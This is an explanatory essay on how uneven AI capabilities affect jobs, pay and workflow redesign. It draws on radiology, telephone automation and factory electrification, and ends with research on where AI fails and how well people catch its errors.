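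Both models predict sudden jumps in automation, but they differ on what happens before the jump. With the focus effect, the first automated tasks can already make a worker much more productive. With Trammell's learning effect, they barely matter, and can even reduce output if a firm insists on automating them. In the four-task example, if losing touch with the two automated tasks halved the worker's productivity at the other two, output would fall from 1 to 0.64. Which model fits probably depends on the task. A lawyer learns little about a client's case from booking meetings but may learn a great deal from reading the documents.

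### Whether customers want more

Suppose 100 people do the four-task job and automation raises each person's output from 1 to 2.56. If customers want no more than before, the firm needs only 39 of them, a loss of 61 percent of the jobs. Someone counting automated tasks would predict a loss of 50 percent. So Gans and Goldfarb's conclusion that exposure overstates job losses holds only if customers want much more, or better, output.

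The *elasticity of demand*, $\varepsilon$, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If pay stays the same, the machines cost almost nothing and the firm passes all the savings on to customers, multiplying productivity by $g$ multiplies employment by $g^{\varepsilon - 1}$. If productivity rises by a factor of 2.56, the firm would keep about 63 of its 100 workers at an elasticity of 0.5, keep all of them at 1, and employ 160 at 1.5. Imas compares this last case to coal. When steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, total consumption rose because so many new uses became worthwhile.

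A firm can't give the same gain to both its workers and its customers. If it paid the whole gain out as wages, its price would not fall, customers would buy no more than before, and 39 people, each paid much more, would do the work that 100 did.

Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions when automation changes how much expertise a job requires. Gans summarises work by Autor and Neil Thompson on how this depends on which part of the job disappears. If software takes over routine bookkeeping, accounting clerks are left with the exceptions and the difficult clients. Fewer people qualify for that work, so pay can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do what remains, and employment may rise while pay falls.

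### When the last task goes

Now let machines do three of the four tasks at quality $\theta$, while the worker spends all four hours on the last one and reaches quality 4. If a machine could do that last task at quality $\phi$, output would be $4\theta^3$ with the worker and $\phi\theta^3$ without. Keeping the worker therefore adds

$$\theta^3(4 - \phi)$$

When the machines' quality is 1 on all four tasks, the worker adds 3. If the machines improve to 2 on the three tasks they already do but stay at 1 on the last, the worker adds 24. This is the best case for people who work with jagged AI, since every improvement on the other tasks makes them more valuable. But if developers then raise $\phi$, the machines' quality on the last task, to 4, the worker adds nothing. The firm would let the worker go even earlier if the loss in quality cost it less than the wage. The worker could not foresee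 this from their rising pay.

Imas argues that firms' incentives make such an ending likelier in jobs with few tasks, which he calls low-dimensional. Automating one task in a job of 20 leaves a person doing the other 19, but automating the only task in a job removes the job. He imagines a task that costs \$10 million to automate. If 200 people earn \$60,000 each and this is the last thing they do, automating it saves \$12 million a year and pays for itself in ten months. If it takes up a twentieth of their time, the saving is about \$600,000 a year and the investment takes nearly 17 years to pay off. (The focus effect would shorten that somewhat.)

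A reader commenting on the essay writes that firms may invest little in automating a complex office job until outside developers have automated nearly all of it, and then quickly automate the rest. The reader sums up the message to these workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not."

For this reason Imas worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, although consultants score much higher on exposure to AI. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and he thinks long-haul trucking consists mostly of driving. A consultant has at least seven or eight tasks that depend on one another.

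The weakness of this argument is that the number of tasks in a job depends on who counts them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist whom Willison quotes, suspects that most people couldn't divide their own job into a list of tasks and automate the whole job by automating each one. They find this plausible for other people's jobs because they don't know the details. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect their vehicles and deal with breakdowns, and a firm that removes the driver has to find someone else to do that.

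### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

In his One Useful Thing reply to Pueyo, Mollick discusses the last remaining task from the developers' side. He uses *bottleneck* to mean a weak spot that keeps a person necessary. In one example, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine all the good studies on a medical question. The model did in two days what would normally take about 12 years, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1 percent of the errors, yet they meant an expert still had to finish the job. Agents can now open files and send emails, so this bottleneck has probably gone.

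The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electrical power systems, used the term *reverse salient* for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Mollick thinks that fixing one can open up a whole category of work to AI, and his main example is making slides. Language models were already good at choosing and condensing the material, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google's image generator could draw readable text, the company's NotebookLM could make each slide as a picture. The same improvement helped with documents and other visual work.

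A long list of tasks protects workers less when AI developers work on automating the remaining ones. In Imas's example, one firm pays \$10 million to automate one task for itself. A developer that fixes an AI weakness affecting thousands of firms can spread the cost over all of them, so a job may lose its last human task without the employer planning to automate it. Some bottlenecks are not weaknesses of AI, though. Mollick points out that even when drug candidates are discovered faster, clinical trials still need patients and time.

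### Radiology as a test

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the usual test case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, advised people to "stop training radiologists now" because algorithms would soon read images better than doctors. The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* instead predicted that AI would give radiologists more time for the rest of their job, and that cheaper scans would increase demand.

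Radiologists have had more AI tools to choose from than any other doctors. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,094 of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA, the US medical regulator, had authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. The total for all specialties had passed 1,600 by September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

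Demand for radiologists has nevertheless grown. A Learning Day's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) quotes figures collected by the writer Deena Mousa showing that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Faster, Please!'s *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't* reports that radiology staff numbers rose even where more than 250 algorithms had taken over chores such as measuring kidneys.

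Pay has risen too. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports that the physician network Doximity found radiologists earned an average of \$609,684 in 2025, up 6.6 percent, compared with 2 percent for all physicians. A survey by the medical site Medscape put the average lower, at \$571,000, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. Medscape's first survey, in 2011, put it at \$350,000, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology rises to the No. 3 highest paid specialty, surpassing cardiology*. That is a rise of 63 percent, but American consumer prices rose by nearly half over the same period, so the real gain is much smaller.

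These figures fit the prediction that a job with many tasks survives the automation of some of them. They are weaker evidence for the focus effect, because a shortage of radiologists would also raise pay. Interventional radiologists, who use scans to guide procedures they carry out by hand, had the fastest pay growth of any specialty in the Doximity survey, at 10.8 percent. This growth could be a result of value moving to the tasks that machines can't do, but a shortage of these doctors could also explain it. A better test of the focus effect would compare how well radiologists diagnose difficult cases before and after AI takes over their routine ones.

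In practice, AI may not free much time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because radiologists have to work out which flagged findings are real. Trammell's programmer has a similar problem when debugging someone else's code.

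People disagree about how much of a radiologist's job AI can do. Narayanan wrote in 2025 that, as far as he could tell, nobody had identified a task at which radiologists beat AI. He took the growing number of radiologists as a sign that treating jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. A radiologist commenting on Mousa's article in Works in Progress wrote that the tools help with simple, tedious tasks such as finding rib fractures but are nowhere near making complex, big-picture diagnoses. Both can be right, because researchers can only compare doctors with AI on tasks they can define, and big-picture diagnosis is hard to define.

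Another reader pointed out that, by the article's figures, radiologists spend 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that, and the rest of their work grew in proportion to the number of scans, hospitals would need 57 percent more scans to keep every radiologist busy. A shortage of radiologic technologists, who carry out the scans, would limit that growth. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than one would expect for a labour market of its size.

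Payment rules also matter. Software that analyses plaque in heart scans rose from 1.9 percent of the relevant insurance claims in late 2025 to 7.1 percent two quarters later, after commercial insurers began to cover it and it received a permanent billing code. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports these figures from MedScout, which sells market data. MedScout also finds that hospitals are buying AI because they are short of radiologists, not to replace them.

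Companies are already trying to automate the next tasks. In June 2026 the FDA gave its "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale, to an Aidoc tool that drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In November its rival Harrison.ai announced the same status for its own report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

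Breast screening may be the part of radiology closest to Imas's low-dimensional job, since it is largely reading one kind of image. The breast imaging specialist Wendie Berg thinks that AI that reads scans on its own and a recent shift towards paying breast radiologists by volume may together bring "dramatic shifts in compensation" (Diagnostic Imaging, *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*, 2026). A doctor paid by volume could lose income quickly if AI took over the routine scans, even while other radiologists' pay kept rising.

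Hospitals would then have to decide what a radiologist's job is. Gans describes two possibilities. One is a broad role that combines advising other doctors with overseeing the software. The other splits the work between a senior clinician who advises and a specialist who monitors the model. Either way, a skill that mattered little in the old job could become central, and the skill that once justified the salary might no longer be part of the job.

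## Redesigning work so that the weak steps matter less

A hospital that buys software for reading scans usually keeps the same steps in the same order, and a person does whatever the software does badly. But a firm can also rearrange the steps, remove some of them, or change its product so that the tasks the software does badly come up less often. In theory the savings are large, but in the two best-documented historical cases firms took decades to get them.

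### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm whose product needs a fixed sequence of steps. One of their examples is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The firm chooses one of three modes for each step:

- *Manual*: a person does the step without AI.
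- *Augmented*: AI does the step, and a person makes the request and checks the result.
- *Automated*: AI does the step and uses the result in its own next step, so no person sees it.

Automated steps therefore occur only inside an AI chain. If the data scientist asks for a draft report, the AI can fetch the data and run the analysis along the way, and the data scientist checks only the draft.

Suppose that making a request and checking the result takes a person $t$ minutes, and that AI gets step $i$ right with probability $q_i$. As with any long task, the chance that the whole chain comes out right is the product of these probabilities. If it comes out wrong, the person asks again, so the average number of tries is one divided by that product. The expected human time is

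$$T = \frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n}$$

The checking time appears once, however long the chain is. To see what difference that makes, take three steps with a ten-minute check:

| Step | Minutes by hand | AI's success rate | Minutes with AI, checked on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90% | 11.1 |
| B | 12 | 70% | 14.3 |
| C | 30 | 90% | 11.1 |

A person is faster than AI at step B alone. If a manager assigned each step to whoever does it faster, the AI would do A and C and the person would do B, for a total of $11.1 + 12 + 11.1 = 34.2$ minutes. Having the AI do all three steps in a chain takes $10/(0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9) = 17.6$ minutes.

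The chain takes less human time because giving B to a person adds more than the 12 minutes that B takes. Without B, the AI could do A and C in one chain, for 12.3 minutes of human time. Including B in the chain adds 5.3 minutes because more tries fail. Giving B to a person instead adds nearly 22 minutes, 12 for the work and about 10 because A now needs its own check. The chain saves time unless the AI's success rate at B falls below about 36 percent.

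Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example in which doing two of the three steps by hand takes less time than using AI, and the AI gets the middle step right only 30 percent of the time. Having AI do all three steps in a chain still takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 when each step is assigned separately.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. One is that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step, though in the A-B-C example the chain would still be faster if its check took 19 minutes instead of 10. Another is that each new try has the same chance of success as the first, although a model that fails once at B may well fail again in the same way. Even so, someone in this example who gave up on the chain after one failed try and went back to doing B by hand would average about 25 minutes, still less than 34.

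The assumption that the checker notices every bad result is harder to defend. Some consultants accepted a brand recommendation from GPT-4 that was well argued but wrong, which shows how a mistake in an early step can get past a check of the final document.

Longer chains rely on that assumption even more. If every step succeeds with probability $q$, human time per step is lowest in chains of about $1/(1-q)$ steps. At 90 percent, the best chain has ten steps and takes 2.9 minutes of human time per step instead of 11.1. At 99 percent, it has a hundred steps and takes 16 seconds per step. Cutting the AI's error rate to a tenth therefore cuts human time per step to about a tenth, which illustrates the optimistic case for automation. But the firm has to run the AI nearly three times for each good result, which the model assumes costs nothing, and at 99 percent someone has to judge a hundred steps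 of work in ten minutes.

### Putting the strong steps side by side

Now suppose the AI succeeds at B only 20 percent of the time. A chain of all three steps would take 62 minutes, so the person does B and the total is 34.2 minutes. But if B can wait until the end, the AI can do A and C as one chain. The total then falls to $12.3 + 12 = 24.3$ minutes, with no improvement in the AI.

Demirer and colleagues call a workflow *fragmented* if the steps that suit AI are scattered through it. In one of their examples, a workflow has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI and costs 28. If the easy steps are next to each other, the cheapest plan chains them and costs 24.2. An exposure index that counted suitable steps would score both workflows the same.

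They also propose a *fragmentation index*, which estimates the lowest possible cost of a workflow without working through every arrangement. If each check takes one unit of time and every step takes a person at least that long, only one term of the index depends on the order of the steps:

$$-\left(q_1 q_2 + q_2 q_3 + \dots + q_{m-1} q_m\right)$$

Each product is large only when two neighbouring steps both suit AI. With B at 20 percent, the products sum to 0.36 in the order A-B-C and 0.99 in the order A-C-B. The index is therefore 0.63 units lower for the second order, or about 6 minutes, while the true saving is about 10 minutes. Demirer and colleagues prove that under these conditions the index always lies between 0.25 and 1.25 times the lowest cost, so it is a rough guide.

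Many workflows don't allow much reordering, of course. Nobody can draft a report before doing the analysis.

### Gains that arrive in jumps

With A and C unchanged and the steps in their original order, the least human time depends on the AI's success rate at B as follows:

| AI's success rate at B | Cheapest arrangement | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Person does B | 34.2 |
| 30% | Person does B | 34.2 |
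| 50% | One chain | 24.7 |
| 70% | One chain | 17.6 |
| 90% | One chain | 13.7 |

Raising the success rate from 10 to 30 percent saves no time. Raising it from 30 to 50 percent saves more than a quarter of the time, and each further 20-point increase saves less than the one before. Demirer and colleagues call the points at which the best arrangement of the work changes *reorganisation thresholds*.

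Over a longer period, firms can also move the boundaries between jobs. In the model, a worker's pay rises with the skills the whole job requires, and the firm pays for all those skills even during tasks that don't need them. A university, for example, pays a professor's wage for time spent wiping the board. Splitting a job into narrower ones avoids that waste, but each split adds a hand-off, in which one person has to explain the work to the next. In one example with three tasks, three separate jobs are cheapest if hand-offs are free. With realistic hand-offs, combining the first two tasks is cheapest because passing work between them takes so long.

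AI affects both sides of this trade-off. A chain removes the need for some skills, which favors broad jobs, but AI can also write hand-off notes, which favors narrow ones. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger.

### Traces of chains in current work

If firms are already chaining steps, the steps that people give to AI should come in consecutive runs. A step should be more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it do, and workflows whose AI-suitable steps are scattered should use AI less than their exposure suggests. Demirer and colleagues test these three predictions on two sets of workflows.

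The larger set is O\*NET, the US catalogue of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. The researchers used existing research on exposure to label which tasks suit AI, and records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to label which tasks people actually use AI for. O\*NET doesn't give the order of the tasks, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

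The other set is 525 business processes, such as procurement and after-sales service, whose steps practitioners had written down in order. These have no AI labels, so each step was given the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. Many steps had no good match, and only 4 percent of all steps were labelled as done by AI, compared with 13 percent in O\*NET.

| Prediction | Occupations, order written by a language model | Business processes, order written by practitioners |
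|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in shuffled data | Average run of 1.16 steps, longer than in shuffled data |
| AI neighbours make a step likelier to go to AI | 4 to 6 percentage points for each adjacent neighbour | Too few cases to test |
| Scattered steps mean less use of AI | No detectable effect | 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less for each standard deviation of scatter |

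To test whether neighbouring steps matter, the researchers compared similar tasks that appear in several occupations. Without further controls, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the step immediately before or after it. This gap shrank by about half when they compared only occupations in the same family or tasks of the same type. In those comparisons, whether AI did the steps two places away made no difference.

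The effect of neighbouring tasks is fairly large, given how few tasks AI does overall, but it comes entirely from the data in which a language model chose the order of tasks. The researchers reached the same conclusions with ten other prompts, and their method largely recovered the true order in workflows where they knew it. The third prediction holds only for the business processes. The researchers suggest this is because the real order is known there, which is plausible but also convenient for the theory.

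A bigger gap is that the data can't show a chain directly. They record that people use Claude for two adjacent tasks, but not whether anyone checked the work in between. Someone who asks for an analysis, reads it carefully and then asks for a summary would count as a run of two, even though a chain avoids this step-by-step checking. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. The usage records also predate agents that could finish week-long tasks, so chains today are probably longer than 1.45 steps.

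### Making the weak step easier or rarer

Chaining tolerates a weak step, but a firm can also improve the step itself. The simplest way is to give the model a tool, such as a program that counts or keeps better notes. If the step is common enough to justify the cost, the firm can use a specialist model instead, such as radiology software that looks for a single kind of finding. Raising the AI's success rate at step B from 70 to 95 percent would cut the three-step chain from 17.6 minutes to 13.

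If nobody can improve the step, the firm can limit which cases the AI receives. Suppose the AI's 70 percent success rate at B is an average across two kinds of case. It succeeds on 85 percent of ordinary cases, which make up 80 percent of the total, but on only 10 percent of odd ones. Chaining every case would then take 36.3 minutes on average, longer than leaving B to a person, because the AI fails repeatedly on the odd cases. If the firm chains only the ordinary cases and has a person do B in the odd ones, the average falls to 18.5 minutes. Driverless taxi companies similarly operate only in areas they have mapped. This approach requires the firm to identify the odd cases before the AI starts.

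Changing the product can remove the difficulty. A checkout scanner doesn't need to recognise a tin of soup if the manufacturer prints a code on it. A crane doesn't need to grip sacks, barrels and crates if they all arrive in one standard box. These changes are expensive because they involve other people. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a study of telephone automation, notes that barcodes required stores to buy inventory software and train their staff, and suppliers to change their packaging. Containers required new ships and ports.

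### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones 30 years later, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California.

AT&T seemed well placed to automate faster. It was the largest employer in the United States by the 1920s, operators made up more than half of its workforce, and it manufactured its own equipment. The machines caused part of the delay. Trials in the early 1900s neither saved money nor improved the service, and automatic switches did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. AT&T then began to recommend the switches for large cities.

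The rest of the delay is more relevant to AI. Connecting a call was a narrow task, but Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T had built nearly everything else around the operators who did it. They also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, and helped callers who had the wrong number. To replace them, AT&T had to make dozens of other changes, including new telephones, directories, billing methods and sometimes buildings. It also needed regulators to approve new prices.

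One problem was that callers asked for a number by saying the name of an exchange followed by four digits. Machines of the time could not understand a spoken name, and a dial had only numbers. AT&T printed letters next to the numbers so that callers could dial the first three letters of the name. In effect, this gave the machine's weakest step to the customers, and AT&T then had to teach them how to do it through newspapers, radio and cinema announcements. Some were annoyed at having to dial their own calls.

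Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show why AT&T couldn't automate the switching and leave the rest for later. Each activity, such as billing, costs less if it uses the same technology as the switching. Suppose an activity costs 1 unit before any savings, matching the switching technology saves 0.2, and automating the switching and automating the activity each save 0.15.

| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity |
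|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| Switching only | 0.85 |
| Everything | 0.50 |

Automating only the switching makes the firm worse off, because losing the match outweighs the saving. Automating everything is much better, but the firm has to pay for all the new equipment at once. A firm in this position may change nothing for years and then make many changes together.

Once the machines worked, AT&T adopted them in big cities first. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can make over a billion different connections. Large cities therefore needed ever more operators and gained the most from automation. Automatic dialling covered 32 percent of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. By then, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those ranked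 below 500th.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which could also explain why it automated slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross think this is unlikely, because regulation rewarded the company for investing in equipment, and state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia took 64 and 79 years to automate. But some small independent companies, which may have had less to redesign, adopted Strowger's switches well before AT&T did, often in rural places where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night.

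The researchers compared census data for cities of up to 100,000 people before and after the switch to dial, and found that the number of operators fell by nearly half. Telephone companies still needed people for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and the operators who remained were older on average, probably because the remaining calls were harder. The companies also hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, so total employment in the industry fell by only about 30 percent.

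Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that as clerical and service work grew, young women who reached working age later were just as likely to have jobs as before. But women who were telephone operators when the machines arrived were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

### Electric motors in factories designed for steam

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a nineteenth-century factory drew its power from one large steam engine or water wheel. This turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows under the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire room.

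Factories began using electric motors in 1883, and at first most of them just replaced the steam engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and pulleys. This helped mills far from cheap water power, but it changed nothing on the factory floor.

Later, factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called *unit drive*. The main advantage was that machines no longer had to stand near a shaft. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that this made single-storey factories possible, with machines placed in the order materials passed through them. The buildings could be lighter because they no longer held up heavy shafts, and a factory could alter one section without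 stopping the others.

Electricity supplied just over half of the power for factory machinery in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Cheap power from large generating stations arrived only after about 1914, which explains some of the delay. David and Wright attribute most of it to the old factories, which still worked too well to be worth replacing. Firms got the full benefit of electricity when the investment boom of the 1920s led them to build new factories. Some older plants were still turning their shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

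The gains were large when they came. In the series that Devine uses, manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 87 percent in the 40 years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

Electrification was probably not the only cause of the productivity surge in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and industrial wages in the 1920s were 50 to 70 percent higher, after inflation, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer, which also raises productivity. David and Wright think the surge needed both electrification and these changes in the labor market, and that each strengthened the other.

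Even so, the manufacturing boom had a much smaller effect on the economy as a whole. Over the decade, output relative to the labour and capital used rose by 76 percent in manufacturing but by about 22 percent, or roughly 2 percent a year, across private business.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work can make a firm look less productive before it looks more productive. Suppose 100 people each make one unit of a product a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing to redesign the work, and after that the 100 people make 120 units a year. Measured output per person goes from 1 to 0.9 and then to 1.2. It dips because official statistics count a new machine as investment but mostly don't count a better way of working, since nobody sells it. If they counted the redesign as worth the ten units a year that the firm gave up, productivity would not fall. In 2021 the economists Erik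 Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

Demirer and colleagues say that their thresholds explain the curve, but the thresholds explain only the flat part and the later rise, not the dip. In their model, a better AI can never increase human time, because the firm can always keep its old arrangement and changing it is free. The dip comes from the cost of redesigning work, which was the expensive part for AT&T.

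Redesigning work around AI should be faster in some respects, because a chain of AI steps needs no new building and a firm can try a different arrangement in an afternoon. But AT&T also had to change billing, prices and the habits of its customers, and a firm that automates its tax advice or its insurance claims may have to do the same. New firms have no old arrangement to protect, so they may get the gains first, as the new factories did in the 1920s.

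AI also improves much faster than telephone switches did, which gives firms a reason to wait. Suppose a firm spends 500 hours moving B to the end of its workflow, which saves ten minutes on each of 1,000 jobs a year. The firm would recover those hours in three years. But if the AI's success rate at B rises to 90 percent after one year, a single chain in the original order takes only 13.7 minutes, and the firm has recovered only a third of the hours it spent.

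## Knowing where AI fails, and what checking its work costs

A firm can work around a model's weak spots only if someone there knows where they are. Suppose a model decides 100 insurance claims and gets 95 right, and all five errors are among the ten claims for water damage. If checking a claim takes six minutes, a manager who knows that the model errs only on water damage can check those ten claims in an hour. A manager who knows only that the model is 95 percent accurate has to check all 100, which takes ten hours, or accept five wrong decisions.

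### A model of hidden weak spots

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, built an economic model around this difference. He places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random with an average of $\lambda$ points per unit of length. Between two known points it has to estimate. The true answers wander randomly along the line, so for a task at distance $a$ from one known point and $b$ from the next, the expected squared error is

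$$\sigma^2 = \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of the gap between two known points. Users may know the AI's average quality, but they can't see where the known points are, so they don't know $\sigma^2$ for a given task.

The average also makes the AI look better than it is, because more tasks fall in long gaps than in short ones. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the way on the long one, so the span they are on averages $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, and the expected squared error is $1/(3\lambda)$.

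Using the AI on a task is worth $1 - \sigma^2/q$, where $q$ is the amount of error the user can tolerate, and not using it is worth 0. A user who can't see how reliable the AI is on each task has to use it for everything or nothing, and will use it only if $q \geq 1/(3\lambda)$. A user who can see this uses it only on tasks where $\sigma^2$ is below $q$, and so always gains something. When $q = 1/(3\lambda)$, the first user gains nothing, while Gans's formulas imply that the second uses the AI on about 60 percent of tasks and gets about a third of the value that perfect answers would bring.

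In this model, better AI means more known points. Doubling them turns the 2- and 8-metre spans into spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80 percent of the way on the long ones. So errors shrink everywhere, but the AI stays just as uneven relative to its own average. But where new knowledge goes matters a lot. One extra support in the middle of the 8-metre span cuts the walker's average span from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while one in the middle of the 2-metre span cuts it only to 6.6. A benchmark that counts each span once would give the same average, 3.3 metres, in both cases.

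Unevenness lasts in Gans's model because it assumes that new knowledge is added in random places. In practice, developers target failures they know about, and in the betting-game experiment the stronger AI models were much more consistent across similar games. Even in Gans's model the longest gaps get shorter, so a user with a fixed tolerance for error has less and less to worry about.

### Finding the weak spots

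The manager with the insurance claims could learn where the errors are. If there are ten types of claim, checking five of each takes five hours and has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one error on water damage. Such a short check works only because the manager happened to sort the claims in a way that matches the errors. If the model failed on claims with two policyholders, sorting by type of damage would not reveal where the errors are.

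Rare errors take much longer to rule out. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes that $k$ checks without an error show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate is below about $3/k$. Showing that it is below 1 percent for a single kind of work takes about 300 checks without an error, or 30 hours at six minutes each. Gans finds that learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once. He also notes that people who have learned to avoid a weak spot stop testing it, so they may not notice when a new version of the AI has fixed it.

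Mistakes on easy tasks can be a sign that an AI is hard to predict, but users seem to react to them little more than to mistakes on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this on 577 Americans. Each person watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong, with the errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, which is not a significant difference.

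### Can models predict their own failures?

Nobody would need to map AI's weak spots if it gave a reliable warning each time it reached one, but so far its confidence has been much too high.

| Model | Work | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 100 programming tasks | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | the same tasks | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | the same tasks | 61% | 27% |
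| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open problems in geometry | 62% | 10% |

The programming figures come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), which asked for the predictions after the agent had finished the work and could look at it. The geometry figures come from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which had the model choose and attempt open problems that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. The model solved nine. This design exaggerates the overconfidence, because choosing problems by predicted success favours those whose difficulty the model has underestimated. Human mathematicians also misjudge which open problems they can solve.

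The predictions still helped show which problems were easier. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the same combination in earlier models. All were overconfident, most ranked tasks better than chance, and several grew more overconfident as they worked through a long task. A user can therefore use a model's confidence to decide what to check first, but high confidence is not a good enough reason to skip a check.

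Training can improve a model's ability to predict its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small models rewarded for accurate confidence during training learned to give a usable early warning without becoming worse at the tasks. They learned to predict which tasks they would fail, which is what a firm needs to know when deciding where to put people, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. The clear results come from only two text-based games, though.

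Warnings seem to help the people who receive them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on cases that an AI got wrong. The clinicians diagnosed 63 percent of these cases correctly on their own, 53 percent with the AI's prediction, and 62 percent when the AI withheld predictions it was unsure of. But withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more conditions that patients had.

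### How often people catch the errors

In a survey of 1,503 Americans, many respondents said they check AI answers, for example by comparing them with other online sources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Experimental results are less reassuring.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people short reasoning puzzles and the option of asking an AI assistant that they had secretly set to be right or wrong. People were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in the experiment with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender,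 study finds* reports that a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 percent.

Trusting an assistant that is usually right can be sensible, even if it sometimes misleads people. Another experiment tried to rule this out as the reason why people follow wrong answers by using a model that was usually wrong on the questions. People with access to it answered 9 percent correctly, or 16 percent if they were paid for accuracy, while people without AI answered 27 percent correctly, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

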